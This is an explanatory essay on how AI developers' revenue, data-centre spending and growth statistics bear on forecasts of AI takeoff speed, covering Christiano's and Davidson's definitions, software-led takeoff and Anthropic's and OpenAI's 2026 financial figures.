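# What AI revenue, capital spending and growth statistics say about how fast AI will take off

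## Takeoff speed and the economic signs that might reveal it

AI "takeoff" is the transition from AI that is useful in some kinds of work to AI that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive work. A fast takeoff would last months to about two years. A gradual one would take several years or decades, and its economic effects would grow large well before the end. Forecasters care about takeoff speed because it determines how much time governments, companies and safety researchers would have between the first unmistakable signs and the arrival of systems that nobody can match.

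Much of what people now call a fast takeoff would be moderate by the definitions in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom put a fast takeoff at minutes to days, a moderate one at months or years and a slow one at decades or centuries, as Daniel Kokotajlo recounts in a historical study for the research group AI Impacts. Writers also measure takeoff from different starting points. Bostrom measured from human-level AI to superintelligence, while others start much earlier, with AI that can do a modest share of human work. So a three-year takeoff in one forecast and a six-month takeoff in another may describe the same future.

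### When it starts and how long it lasts

Takeoff speed is separate from the date at which takeoff begins, so an early takeoff could still be gradual. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes a slow and a fast takeoff from the same starting point. She supposes that in mid-2028 AI can automate all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On the "slow" view, AI systems then improve their successors, but this feedback also requires machines to automate the physical side of AI production, so the transformation takes years and outsiders see physical signs of it. On the fast view, AI is far beyond human ability within months.

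A fast takeoff could come late. For example, AI systems might stay useful but limited until 2045, when one developer automates its own research and within six months has systems that outclass everyone. The essay *Foom & Doom 1* doesn't tie its scenario to a particular year, but it describes an extremely fast takeoff, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months.

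People often confuse how fast takeoff will be with how soon it will happen, partly because "slow" sounds like "late". *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* says its writer misread "slow takeoff" in roughly this way for a long time.

The speed of takeoff is linked to its date, but not in a simple way. The research group Forethought, in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, expects a slower takeoff if AI research becomes fully automatic in 2045 than if that happens much sooner. Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy, seems to argue the opposite in the full *Takeoff speeds report*. He says that for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a faster takeoff means a later arrival, because the weaker systems did less to help build the stronger ones. The two claims can both be right, because a late date suggests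 that the problem is hard, and Davidson's simulations produce slower takeoffs when it is hard.

### Two economic definitions

In a 2018 blog post, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that most later writers quote. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He applied the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

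The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. Without this requirement, every takeoff would meet the condition, because if output doubles in a single year, any four-year period containing that year also shows a doubling, so long as output doesn't shrink in the other three years.

Doubling times can be converted to yearly growth rates, because output growing at a constant yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

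| Yearly growth of output | Time to double | Where the figure comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | roughly the recent pace of the world economy |
| 9% | 8 years | Christiano's eight-year doubling |
| 19% | 4 years | Christiano's four-year doubling |
| 41% | 2 years | Christiano's two-year doubling |
| 100% | 1 year | Christiano's one-year doubling |

Even a "slow" takeoff by this standard therefore includes four years in which the world economy grows by an average of 19% a year, about six times its recent pace.

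Kokotajlo checked whether world output had ever doubled in N years without first completing a doubling in 4N years or less. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, though the estimates for those millennia are sparse. Davidson turned the test into a scale based on the ratio between successive doubling times, where 4 or more is fast and 2 or less is slow. In his table, all five doublings of world output since 1913 had ratios below 2. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be unlike anything in modern economic records, which is a reason to be cautious about expecting one, but also to doubt that those records could rule one out.

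The other definition concerns what AI can do. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does, which includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the turning of the wrench. Davidson weights each task by its share of what people earned from cognitive tasks in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their software and working habits, and could make them within a year if they prioritised it. "Automate" means that there is also enough computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace the people doing the task.

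Davidson acknowledges that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as driverless cars could meet a 5% threshold, and by 50% the world might already look very different. He also puts a rough dollar value on the 20% threshold. World output was about $100 trillion a year, about half of it went to pay for human labour, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion. By the same arithmetic, one per cent of tasks is worth about $500 billion a year. These figures are additions to output, which can exceed the revenue of AI sellers.

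Davidson's simulation gave a median of about three years between the two points, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. That median falls between what most people would call a fast takeoff and a gradual one. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a forum summary of the work, he gives about a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year even if capability rises without any jumps.

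Anyone with data on world output over time can apply Christiano's definition, but only after the fact. Nobody has a good way to measure takeoff by Davidson's definition, though it is closer to what people worry about.

They can also lead to different conclusions about the same future. Davidson separates capability takeoff, the speed at which AI's abilities improve, from impact takeoff, the speed at which its effects on the world grow. Regulation or safety worries could keep very capable systems out of most businesses for decades, so a fast capability takeoff could come with a slow impact takeoff. Impact takeoff could also be the faster of the two, if companies adopt advanced systems with less delay than they adopted clumsy ones. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a short essay on Christiano's test, describes how AI could improve steadily for years as a tiny part of the economy, with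 total output jumping only when that part becomes big enough to matter.

Physical limits also constrain how much AI can raise output, because production still needs materials, such as bricks for houses. In the growth model behind the *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of machines and buildings stay fixed. Davidson calls economic measures lagging indicators of what AI can do.

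### Software-led takeoff

A takeoff would be hardest to recognize in economic statistics if it came mainly from AI improving AI methods, with little growth in the stock of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how this software-led takeoff would work. AI systems take over more of the work of AI research, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. This larger workforce finds better algorithms, training data and procedures. These make the next systems more capable and reduce the computing power they need, so the same chips can run a larger and more capable workforce, and the cycle repeats. A developer can put an improved system to work almost at once, whereas adding hardware requires manufacturing and construction that often take years.

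Whether the cycle accelerates depends on what Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, *r*. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because the growing workforce more than makes up for good ideas getting harder to find. The pace holds steady if *r* is exactly 1 and slows if it is lower. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

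Much depends on that last condition. Experiments need chips, a big training run can take three months or more, some tasks may be hard to automate, and the data behind the estimates of *r* are limited. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains so far are below the threshold for such an explosion, though they think newer systems are getting close.

The early part of a software-led takeoff would be hard to see from outside because developers use their newest systems internally first. Capability might grow quickly without a new product, extra chip orders or any change in national output. There could still be indirect evidence, since the chips used for research cost money and could otherwise serve paying customers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, calls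 the degree to which AI accelerates AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains. It says developers should monitor this themselves, because outsiders who infer it from indirect signals would do far worse. Revenue, investment and GDP are all indirect signals in this sense.

### What the economic figures measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. If a miller sells flour for $1 and a baker turns it into a $3 loaf, GDP rises by $3, not $4.

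Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. If a bakery's staff bake 110 loaves in the hours they used to need for 100, their labour productivity has risen by 10%.

Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. Economists get it by subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of hours)

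If output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and hours by 1%, and owners of capital receive a third of income, growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is 3 − 1 − 0.67, or about 1.3%. A bakery that buys a second oven may bake more loaves per hour with no gain in TFP, while a better baking schedule raises both. A wave of AI data-centre building adds to capital, so it can likewise raise output per hour before anyone becomes more efficient.

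Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years. A developer that pays $10 billion for chips it will use for five years records $10 billion of capex now and deducts perhaps $2 billion a year from its profits. Recognised revenue is income booked in a past period under accounting rules. If a customer pays $1,200 on 1 October for a year's subscription, the seller has recognised $300 by the end of December.

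Run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, commonly one month's sales times twelve. When a company is growing quickly, its run rate can be much higher than its revenue for the year. For example, if a company sells $1 billion in January and its monthly sales grow by 10% a month, its December run rate is about $34 billion, but its revenue for the year is about $21 billion. Both figures are accurate, but they measure different things, so a headline that compares one firm's run rate with another's annual revenue is misleading.

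Nominal figures use current prices, and real figures adjust for inflation. If a country's output rises 5% in dollars while prices rise 3%, real growth is about 1.9%. Definitions of takeoff based on output use real output, because high inflation alone could otherwise meet them. Companies nearly always report revenue in nominal terms, and because AI prices can fall, adjusting for them can raise measured growth instead of lowering it. If a developer halves its prices and its usage doubles, its reported revenue stays flat.

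A small AI sector can grow quickly for years before it noticeably raises total growth. Suppose AI makes up 0.1% of an economy and its output doubles every year at constant prices, while everything else grows at 3%. Total growth is 3.1% in the first year, and statisticians could not distinguish the extra 0.1 percentage points from noise. Total growth reaches only about 4.4% in the fifth year, but about 30% in the tenth. Someone who looked only at the level of AI output in the early years would dismiss it, but a forecast based only on its growth rate has to assume that the doubling will continue, which is the point in dispute.

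### How much an observation can separate the scenarios

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose the road outside is wet in the morning, and either it rained overnight or the street-cleaning truck came by. Both would wet the road, so the wet road gives a ratio of 1 and no reason to favour either explanation. But if the roof is wet 95 times in 100 after rain and 5 times in 100 after the truck, a wet roof gives a ratio of 19 in favour of rain. The new odds are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio, so a person who had put the odds of rain at 1 to 4 should move to 19 to 4, or a probability of about 83%.

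Ordinary GDP growth might be only weak evidence about takeoff speed. Suppose, hypothetically, that growth of about 3% in 2026 had a 95% probability if a fast takeoff is going to start in 2030, and an 80% probability if a gradual one is already under way. The ratio is about 1.2, so seeing that growth would raise the probability of the fast takeoff from 50% to 54% for someone who had thought the two equally likely. Forecasters disagree about the real probabilities, in particular about whether output would have to accelerate before a fast takeoff. But any such estimate has to include the starting date, because a year of ordinary growth is consistent with a gradual takeoff in its early stages, a fast takeoff that has not begun, and no takeoff at all.

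Likelihood ratios from several observations can be multiplied only if the observations are independent given the hypothesis, and much of the economic evidence about AI is not. A burst of investor enthusiasm can raise share prices, pay for data centres and fund start-ups that then buy AI services, which adds to AI revenue. Treating share prices, data-centre spending and revenue as separate evidence would then count the same enthusiasm several times.

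## Developers' revenue and what it says about capability

Customers pay for AI because they find it useful, so a developer's revenue is a rough gauge of how much useful work its models do. If revenue follows capability closely enough, a forecaster can estimate when a takeoff might begin by extending the revenue curve to the point where AI takes over much of its own development. Company accounts are less useful for estimating how long the takeoff would last, because no developer has yet published any for a period in which AI did nearly all the research.

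### The record to late 2026

The firmest figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 26 October 2026 it filed an S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. It then revised the document several times, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) came two days before the shares began trading on 19 November. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives the yearly revenue from the original filing, and ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives the quarterly figures Anthropic added on 2 November.

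OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027, so its financial figures come from press reports. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported the latest quarterly revenue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) republishes Bloomberg's report, which relies on one unnamed person. OpenAI declined to comment.

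In the table, "confirmed" means Anthropic disclosed the figure in its filings, "derived" means it was calculated from confirmed figures by subtraction, and "reported" means it comes from the press.

| Company | Period or date | Revenue | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | $41 million | – | Confirmed |
| Anthropic | 2024 | $386 million | 9.4 times 2023 | Confirmed |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.585 billion | 11.9 times 2024 | Confirmed |
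| Anthropic | Third quarter 2025 | $1.38 billion | – | Confirmed |
| Anthropic | Fourth quarter 2025 | $2.04 billion | Up 48% on the previous quarter | Derived |
| Anthropic | First quarter 2026 | $4.73 billion | Up 132% on the previous quarter | Derived |
| Anthropic | Second quarter 2026 | $11.56 billion | Up 144% on the previous quarter | Confirmed |
| Anthropic | First half 2026 | $16.286 billion | 14 times first half 2025 | Confirmed |
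| Anthropic | Third quarter 2026 | $16.96 billion | Up 47% on the previous quarter | Confirmed |
| Anthropic | Run rate, 31 October 2026 | About $81 billion | Up 14% in a month | Confirmed |
| OpenAI | Third quarter 2026 | About $10 billion | Up nearly 50% on the previous quarter | Reported |
| OpenAI | Run rate, end of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Flat over two months | Reported |

Anthropic's revenue growth looks almost steady when measured year on year. Revenue rose about ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was again about 12 times its level a year earlier. Quarterly growth varied much more. Revenue would multiply by about 36 in a year at the second quarter's pace, but by 4.6 at the third quarter's.

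Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, called growth of 47% a slowdown, which it was compared with the spring. But Anthropic grew at almost exactly the same rate in the last quarter of 2025, so growth in the first half of 2026 may have been unusually fast.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offers several reasons for the weak summer: a run of Claude models that users disliked, an impressive rival from OpenAI, problems with how one Claude model retains customers' data, and a dip in usage that is said to happen every third quarter. None of these has much to do with whether the best AI systems were still improving. He also expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and it did in October, the quarter's first month. Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion at the end of July, according to CNBC's *Anthropic tells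 investors annualized revenue run rate climbed to $65 billion* (2026). It grew 9% over the next two months, to about $71 billion, and then 14% in October alone, to $81 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

By contrast, OpenAI's run rate was flat through October and November after its strong third quarter. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections. If customers switch between the two developers, one would be expected to speed up while the other stalls, but two quarters are not enough to establish that pattern.

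Profits are harder to interpret than revenue. Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 came almost entirely from accounting charges on notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes became more costly on paper as the company's valuation rose. Its operating result, which excludes those charges, was a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion.

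### What blurs the curve

Many published comparisons mix run rate with recognised revenue. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Valued at $183 Billion Amid ‘Exponential Growth in Demand’* reported that Anthropic's run rate rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $5 billion in August. Anthropic's recognised revenue for all of 2025 was less than that August run rate. A Chinese-language summary of CNBC's report put 2025 revenue at about $10 billion, more than double the true figure, perhaps because someone mistook a year-end run rate for annual revenue.

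For Anthropic, at least, quarterly revenue and run rate agree once the dates match. Its third-quarter revenue times four is $68 billion, halfway between the run rates it gave for the end of July and the end of September. Its second-quarter revenue times four is $46 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate it announced in May. So its run rates seem to be a fair early indication of the revenue it will later book.

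Sales through cloud resellers make developers' revenues harder to compare. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their own cloud customers, collect the payment and keep a fee. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and records the fee as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of its reseller sales, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Reseller sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026.

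Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports a Reuters estimate that the fees are about 16 cents per dollar of such sales. If that rate still holds, subtracting the fees would lower Anthropic's 2026 revenue by about 8%. Its third-quarter revenue would then be about $15.6 billion, still well above OpenAI's. The press reports don't include the figures needed to make the opposite correction and add back what OpenAI's partners keep. Growth rates hardly change either way, because 8% is small compared with a rise of several hundredfold since 2023.

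A few large customers could also noticeably change revenue growth. Anthropic's five biggest provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average, and none provided more than 10%. If an average-sized one of the five left, Anthropic would lose about 5% of its revenue with no change in what its models can do. That loss would be noticeable but small compared with growth of 47% in a quarter. Dependence on these customers would matter more if several were start-ups that resell Claude inside their own products, since their spending would then depend on investors' enthusiasm as well as on users.

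Demand has broadened quickly below the top five. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports more than 11,900 customers that spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. It also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year before. This rise is hard to explain by curiosity alone, since few businesses would increase their spending ninefold on a tool that didn't work.

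Some of the spending has little to do with useful work in the wider economy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. On nine months' revenue, that would be about $2 billion. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), these customers probably include rival AI companies that train their own models on Claude's answers (distillation). Rivals copy a model because it is good, so this money is evidence of capability, but it could disappear as soon as Anthropic found a way to stop them.

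### From revenue to a forecast

The most explicit attempt to infer capability from revenue comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) try to predict when a developer will build what they call an Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading developer would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They measure takeoff from roughly that point, so they are also estimating when takeoff starts.

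It works in four steps:

1. They compare the leading developer's annualised revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. An exponential curve fits the past, with revenue growing tenfold for every 15 points of ECI. They leave out chip sellers such as Nvidia.
2. Each forecaster guesses how much revenue the leading developer would have when it had just reached the Automated Coder.
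3. The fitted curve turns that revenue into an ECI score, and their model turns the score into an amount of effective compute. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.
4. A simulation estimates when the leading developer will have that much effective compute.

Using the ECI to forecast revenue, instead of simply extending revenue over time, lets the forecast respond to events. If companies build data centres more slowly, effective compute grows more slowly and so does predicted revenue. If AI starts to speed up AI research, both grow faster.

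As a formula, the fit is

R = R₀ × 10^(ΔECI / 15)

where R₀ is today's yearly revenue and ΔECI is the number of points by which the ECI rises. Take R₀ as $46 billion, Anthropic's second-quarter revenue times four, and suppose that the Automated Coder arrives when revenue reaches $1 trillion. The $1 trillion is only an illustration. Revenue then has to multiply by 21.7, and the base-10 logarithm of 21.7 is 1.34, so the ECI has to rise by 1.34 × 15, or about 20 points. Lifland and colleagues put its current pace at about 15 points a year. At that speed the 20 points take 1.3 years, which from the middle of the second quarter of 2026 leads to about September 2027.

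If the ECI rises 15 points a year, the fit implies that revenue grows tenfold each year. Anthropic's revenue has grown that fast for several years, but Lifland and colleagues expect it to slow soon, and their median estimates of the current growth rate are between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, revenue would reach $1 trillion in 1.7 years, around February 2028. The ECI would have risen by about 26 points by then, so assuming slower growth also means assuming that a given increase in revenue takes a larger improvement in capability.

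The next table gives the years from a starting point of $46 billion for other guesses.

| Revenue assumed at the Automated Coder | Growing 10x a year | 6x a year | 3x a year | 2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| $1 trillion | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| $3 trillion | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.0 |

While revenue is growing fast, a tenfold disagreement about the threshold moves the date by only about a year. The growth rate matters far more. If revenue tripled every year, which would still be extraordinary for a company this size, it would reach $1 trillion more than a year later than it would at sixfold growth.

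Starting from the $81 billion run rate of 31 October 2026, revenue reaches $1 trillion in December 2027 at tenfold annual growth and in March 2028 at sixfold. These are two to three months later than the dates calculated from the second-quarter figure, because revenue in between grew more slowly than either assumed rate.

### Why the forecasters prefer another measure

Lifland and colleagues also date the Automated Coder in two other ways. One extends the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The other, which they trust most, extends "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's own programmers. They prefer uplift partly because it is clearer what level of uplift would correspond to the Automated Coder, whereas nobody has a good argument for placing the milestone at $300 billion of revenue rather than $3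 trillion.

A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

The weak point is the value used for today's uplift. METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but thinks its study was biased downwards because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff put their average uplift at 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, but Lifland and colleagues think employees probably overestimate it. The same calculation would give 33 months instead of 21 if the true uplift were 1.2, and 13 months if it were 4.

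Disagreement about today's uplift can move the date by 20 months, while the tenfold range for the revenue threshold in the table above moves it by about 15 months if revenue grows sixfold a year. An unclear threshold is thus less of a problem for the revenue method than it first appears. A better reason to prefer uplift is that it directly measures how much AI helps with AI development, which revenue measures only indirectly.

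Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods, which he takes as some reason for confidence. This agreement may be weaker support than it looks, because the forecasters chose the parameters themselves. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have unconsciously favoured what they already believed. They also disagree with one another. In August 2026, their median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, all assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

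### Revenue against the path in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, in which AI automates its own research during 2027 and then becomes superintelligent within months. In the scenario, the leading developer reaches about $55 billion of annualised revenue in 2026. Anthropic passed that level between May and July 2026, and by the end of October its annualised revenue was almost 50% higher.

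Other parts of the scenario have come true more slowly. Lifland and colleagues judged in August that overall progress was at about 70% to 90% of the speed *AI 2027* described. They estimated that AI's speedup of AI research was especially far behind, mainly because they now think they set its 2025 starting value too high.

This is a mixed result for using revenue to predict a takeoff. A forecast of $55 billion seemed extravagant to many people in early 2025, and its accuracy is evidence that the forecasters judged well how quickly AI would become useful. It is also evidence against the view that businesses would take many years to find uses for these systems. But a software-led takeoff would depend on AI research speeding up, and that speed-up is behind the scenario while revenue is ahead of it, so faster growth in revenue does not necessarily mean faster research.

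The distinctive part of *AI 2027* is also still untested. Its first two years describe AI products that improve and sell quickly, which many people who expect a gradual takeoff could accept without changing their minds. The disagreement is about what happens after AI can do AI research, and revenue before that point would look much the same whether takeoff is fast or gradual.

### How closely revenue follows capability

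The revenue method assumes that a given rise in the ECI always increases revenue by the same proportion. Several things can break this link, some by raising revenue relative to the ECI and others by lowering it.

Falling prices make revenue grow more slowly than use. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in 2026, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) mentions a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, that costs half as much as two others in its range. If prices halve in a year and revenue still grows sixfold, customers must be buying twelve times as much. A price cut can also bring in so many new customers that revenue rises, and OpenAI's third quarter may be an example. The method doesn't account for price, so it can't distinguish a developer whose models are getting better from one whose models are getting cheaper.

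Competition between developers matters because the method tracks whichever one is leading. Anthropic's twelvefold growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 came partly from overtaking OpenAI. A year earlier OpenAI was ahead, with quarterly revenue of roughly $3.4 billion if Bloomberg's source is right that it has since grown almost threefold. So the leading developer's revenue rose about fivefold, from $3.4 billion to $17 billion, while the two companies' combined revenue rose a little under sixfold, from about $4.8 billion to $27 billion.

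These figures mix two accounting methods, but the gap between fivefold and twelvefold growth is too wide for that to explain. The figures suggest that the slower growth assumed by Lifland and colleagues already described the market fairly well in 2026. If ECI rises 15 points a year while revenue grows fivefold a year, a tenfold rise in revenue takes about 21 points, not 15.

The share of a developer's computing power that serves paying customers can also change quickly. Anthropic reports revenue per dollar of computing costs, which it calls compute efficiency. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives this ratio as about 0.7 for the last quarter of 2025 and 2.08 for the second quarter of 2026. Revenue rose 5.7-fold between those quarters. That growth combines a rise of about 1.9-fold in spending on computing with a rise of about threefold in revenue per dollar of that spending.

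Better models probably account for some of that threefold gain, since customers will pay more for them. But Anthropic could have got part of it by serving customers with chips it had been using for research, or by charging a higher margin. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) notes that the company runs its chips as a single pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive. Whatever the mix of causes, the ratio can't triple every six months for long. In the third quarter it fell to about 1.7, as computing costs jumped to around $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Half of that went to short-term capacity, which costs much more than the long contracts that supply most of Anthropic's computing power.

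The same quarters give a rough test of the fitted curve. With the ECI rising steadily by 15 points a year, the curve predicts that revenue will multiply by 3.2 in half a year and by 1.8 in a quarter. Anthropic's revenue multiplied by 5.7 in the half-year to the second quarter of 2026, and then by 1.5 in the next quarter. The curve may describe several years reasonably well, but over a few months other influences on revenue are as large as capability. The surge and the one-quarter slowdown after it are therefore both weak evidence about capability.

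Demand is also concentrated in coding. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had a revenue run rate of more than $500 million in August 2025, about a tenth of the company's total. *meet the father of claude*, a page by the investment firm Inter Capital, puts it at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion in February 2026. These figures leave out programmers who use Claude through other companies' products, so coding's true share is probably larger. According to PYMNTS, The Wall Street Journal partly credits Claude Code for Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

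This concentration helps with the narrow question of when the Automated Coder will arrive, because spending on coding is better evidence of coding ability than spending on customer service would be. It helps much less in judging how near AI is to doing nearly all cognitive work, because programmers are unusually easy to serve. They work in text, can test the results at once and like new tools.

Coding alone might also be too small a market to support the growth the forecasts assume. Suppose, in round numbers, that the world has 30 million programmers who earn an average of $50,000 a year. Their combined pay is $1.5 trillion, so an AI developer with $1 trillion of revenue from coding would take in two-thirds as much as all human programmers. Revenue on that scale would have to come from other occupations as well. Further growth would then depend on how well AI does those jobs, and past data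 provide little evidence about that.

Models that developers don't sell freely are perhaps the most serious problem for anyone using revenue to watch for a takeoff. In November 2026 Anthropic released two variants of one underlying model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) says only organisations vetted for cybersecurity or biomedical research can use Mythos. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that when Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required. A developer that keeps such a promise would earn less than its models' capabilities would allow.

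A developer's own use of its models brings in no revenue. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. A developer whose AI was becoming very good at research might keep more of its chips for that work and sell less. Revenue growth could then slow in the early months of a software-led takeoff, just as capability began to accelerate, and someone who relied on the fitted curve would conclude that progress was slowing.

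### The ceiling

Even if all these links held, revenue could not keep growing tenfold a year for long. Starting at $46 billion, it would reach $460 billion after one year, $4.6 trillion after two and $46 trillion after three. World output in 2025 was $118 trillion, according to a World Bank figure reported by Mint. One company's revenue would then equal 39% of world output, or more than three-quarters of everything the world pays for labour, if labour gets about half of output.

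Even if revenue grew more slowly, at sixfold a year, it would reach $9.9 trillion after three years and exceed today's world output after about four and a half. GDP doesn't count inputs separately, but firms that buy AI as an input have to pay for it out of what they earn, so AI sales can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. Within a few years, either revenue growth must fall sharply or world output must grow faster than modern statistics have ever recorded.

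Davidson valued the start of takeoff, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, at roughly $10 trillion of output a year. Sixfold annual growth would bring a single developer's revenue to about that amount by the middle of 2029, and its AI would probably be worth more than that, since customers usually pay less for a product than it is worth to them. A forecaster who extends the current trend that far is therefore assuming that takeoff will have begun by then, and can't also use the trend as evidence that it will.

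Slower revenue growth, when it comes, will be hard to interpret. Growth must fall unless world output explodes first, so a slowdown would be consistent with a fast takeoff that starts several years later. A slowdown with falling prices and rapidly rising use would suggest that competition was passing the benefits on to customers. Steady prices and flat use would be better evidence that AI had run out of work it could do well.

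For now, the revenue figures are consistent with output statistics that show no unusual growth. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined third-quarter revenue, times four, is about $108 billion, or 0.09% of world output. If that revenue grew sixfold a year, it would pass 1% of world output around the end of 2027. Spending on that scale would be hard to miss in national accounts, whether it appeared as extra output or as money moving away from wages and other suppliers.

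## Data-centre spending and what it reveals about expected returns

A chip takes several years of sales to pay for itself, so data-centre spending depends on what companies think customers will pay for AI later, whereas developers' revenue measures only what customers pay now. This capital expenditure is therefore the nearest thing in company accounts to a forecast of AI's value, though companies can have other motives for it.

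Most of the money comes from "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centres. Here the term means Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company).

### Spending so far and plans for 2027

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) took the 2024 and 2025 figures in the next table from annual reports. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiled the companies' own forecasts for 2026, known as guidance, and most of the third-quarter figures. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

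| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in late October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 65 | 45.2 | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 219 | 360 | 210 | 640 or more | 720–740 |

Microsoft's entries for 2024 and 2025 cover financial years that end in June, so both totals understate calendar-year spending. The economist de Chazal puts the four companies' 2025 spending at $376 billion in *Capacity Growth*, and Fitzgerald's figures imply about $250 billion for 2024. By any of these figures, spending will roughly double in 2026 and reach about three times its 2024 level.

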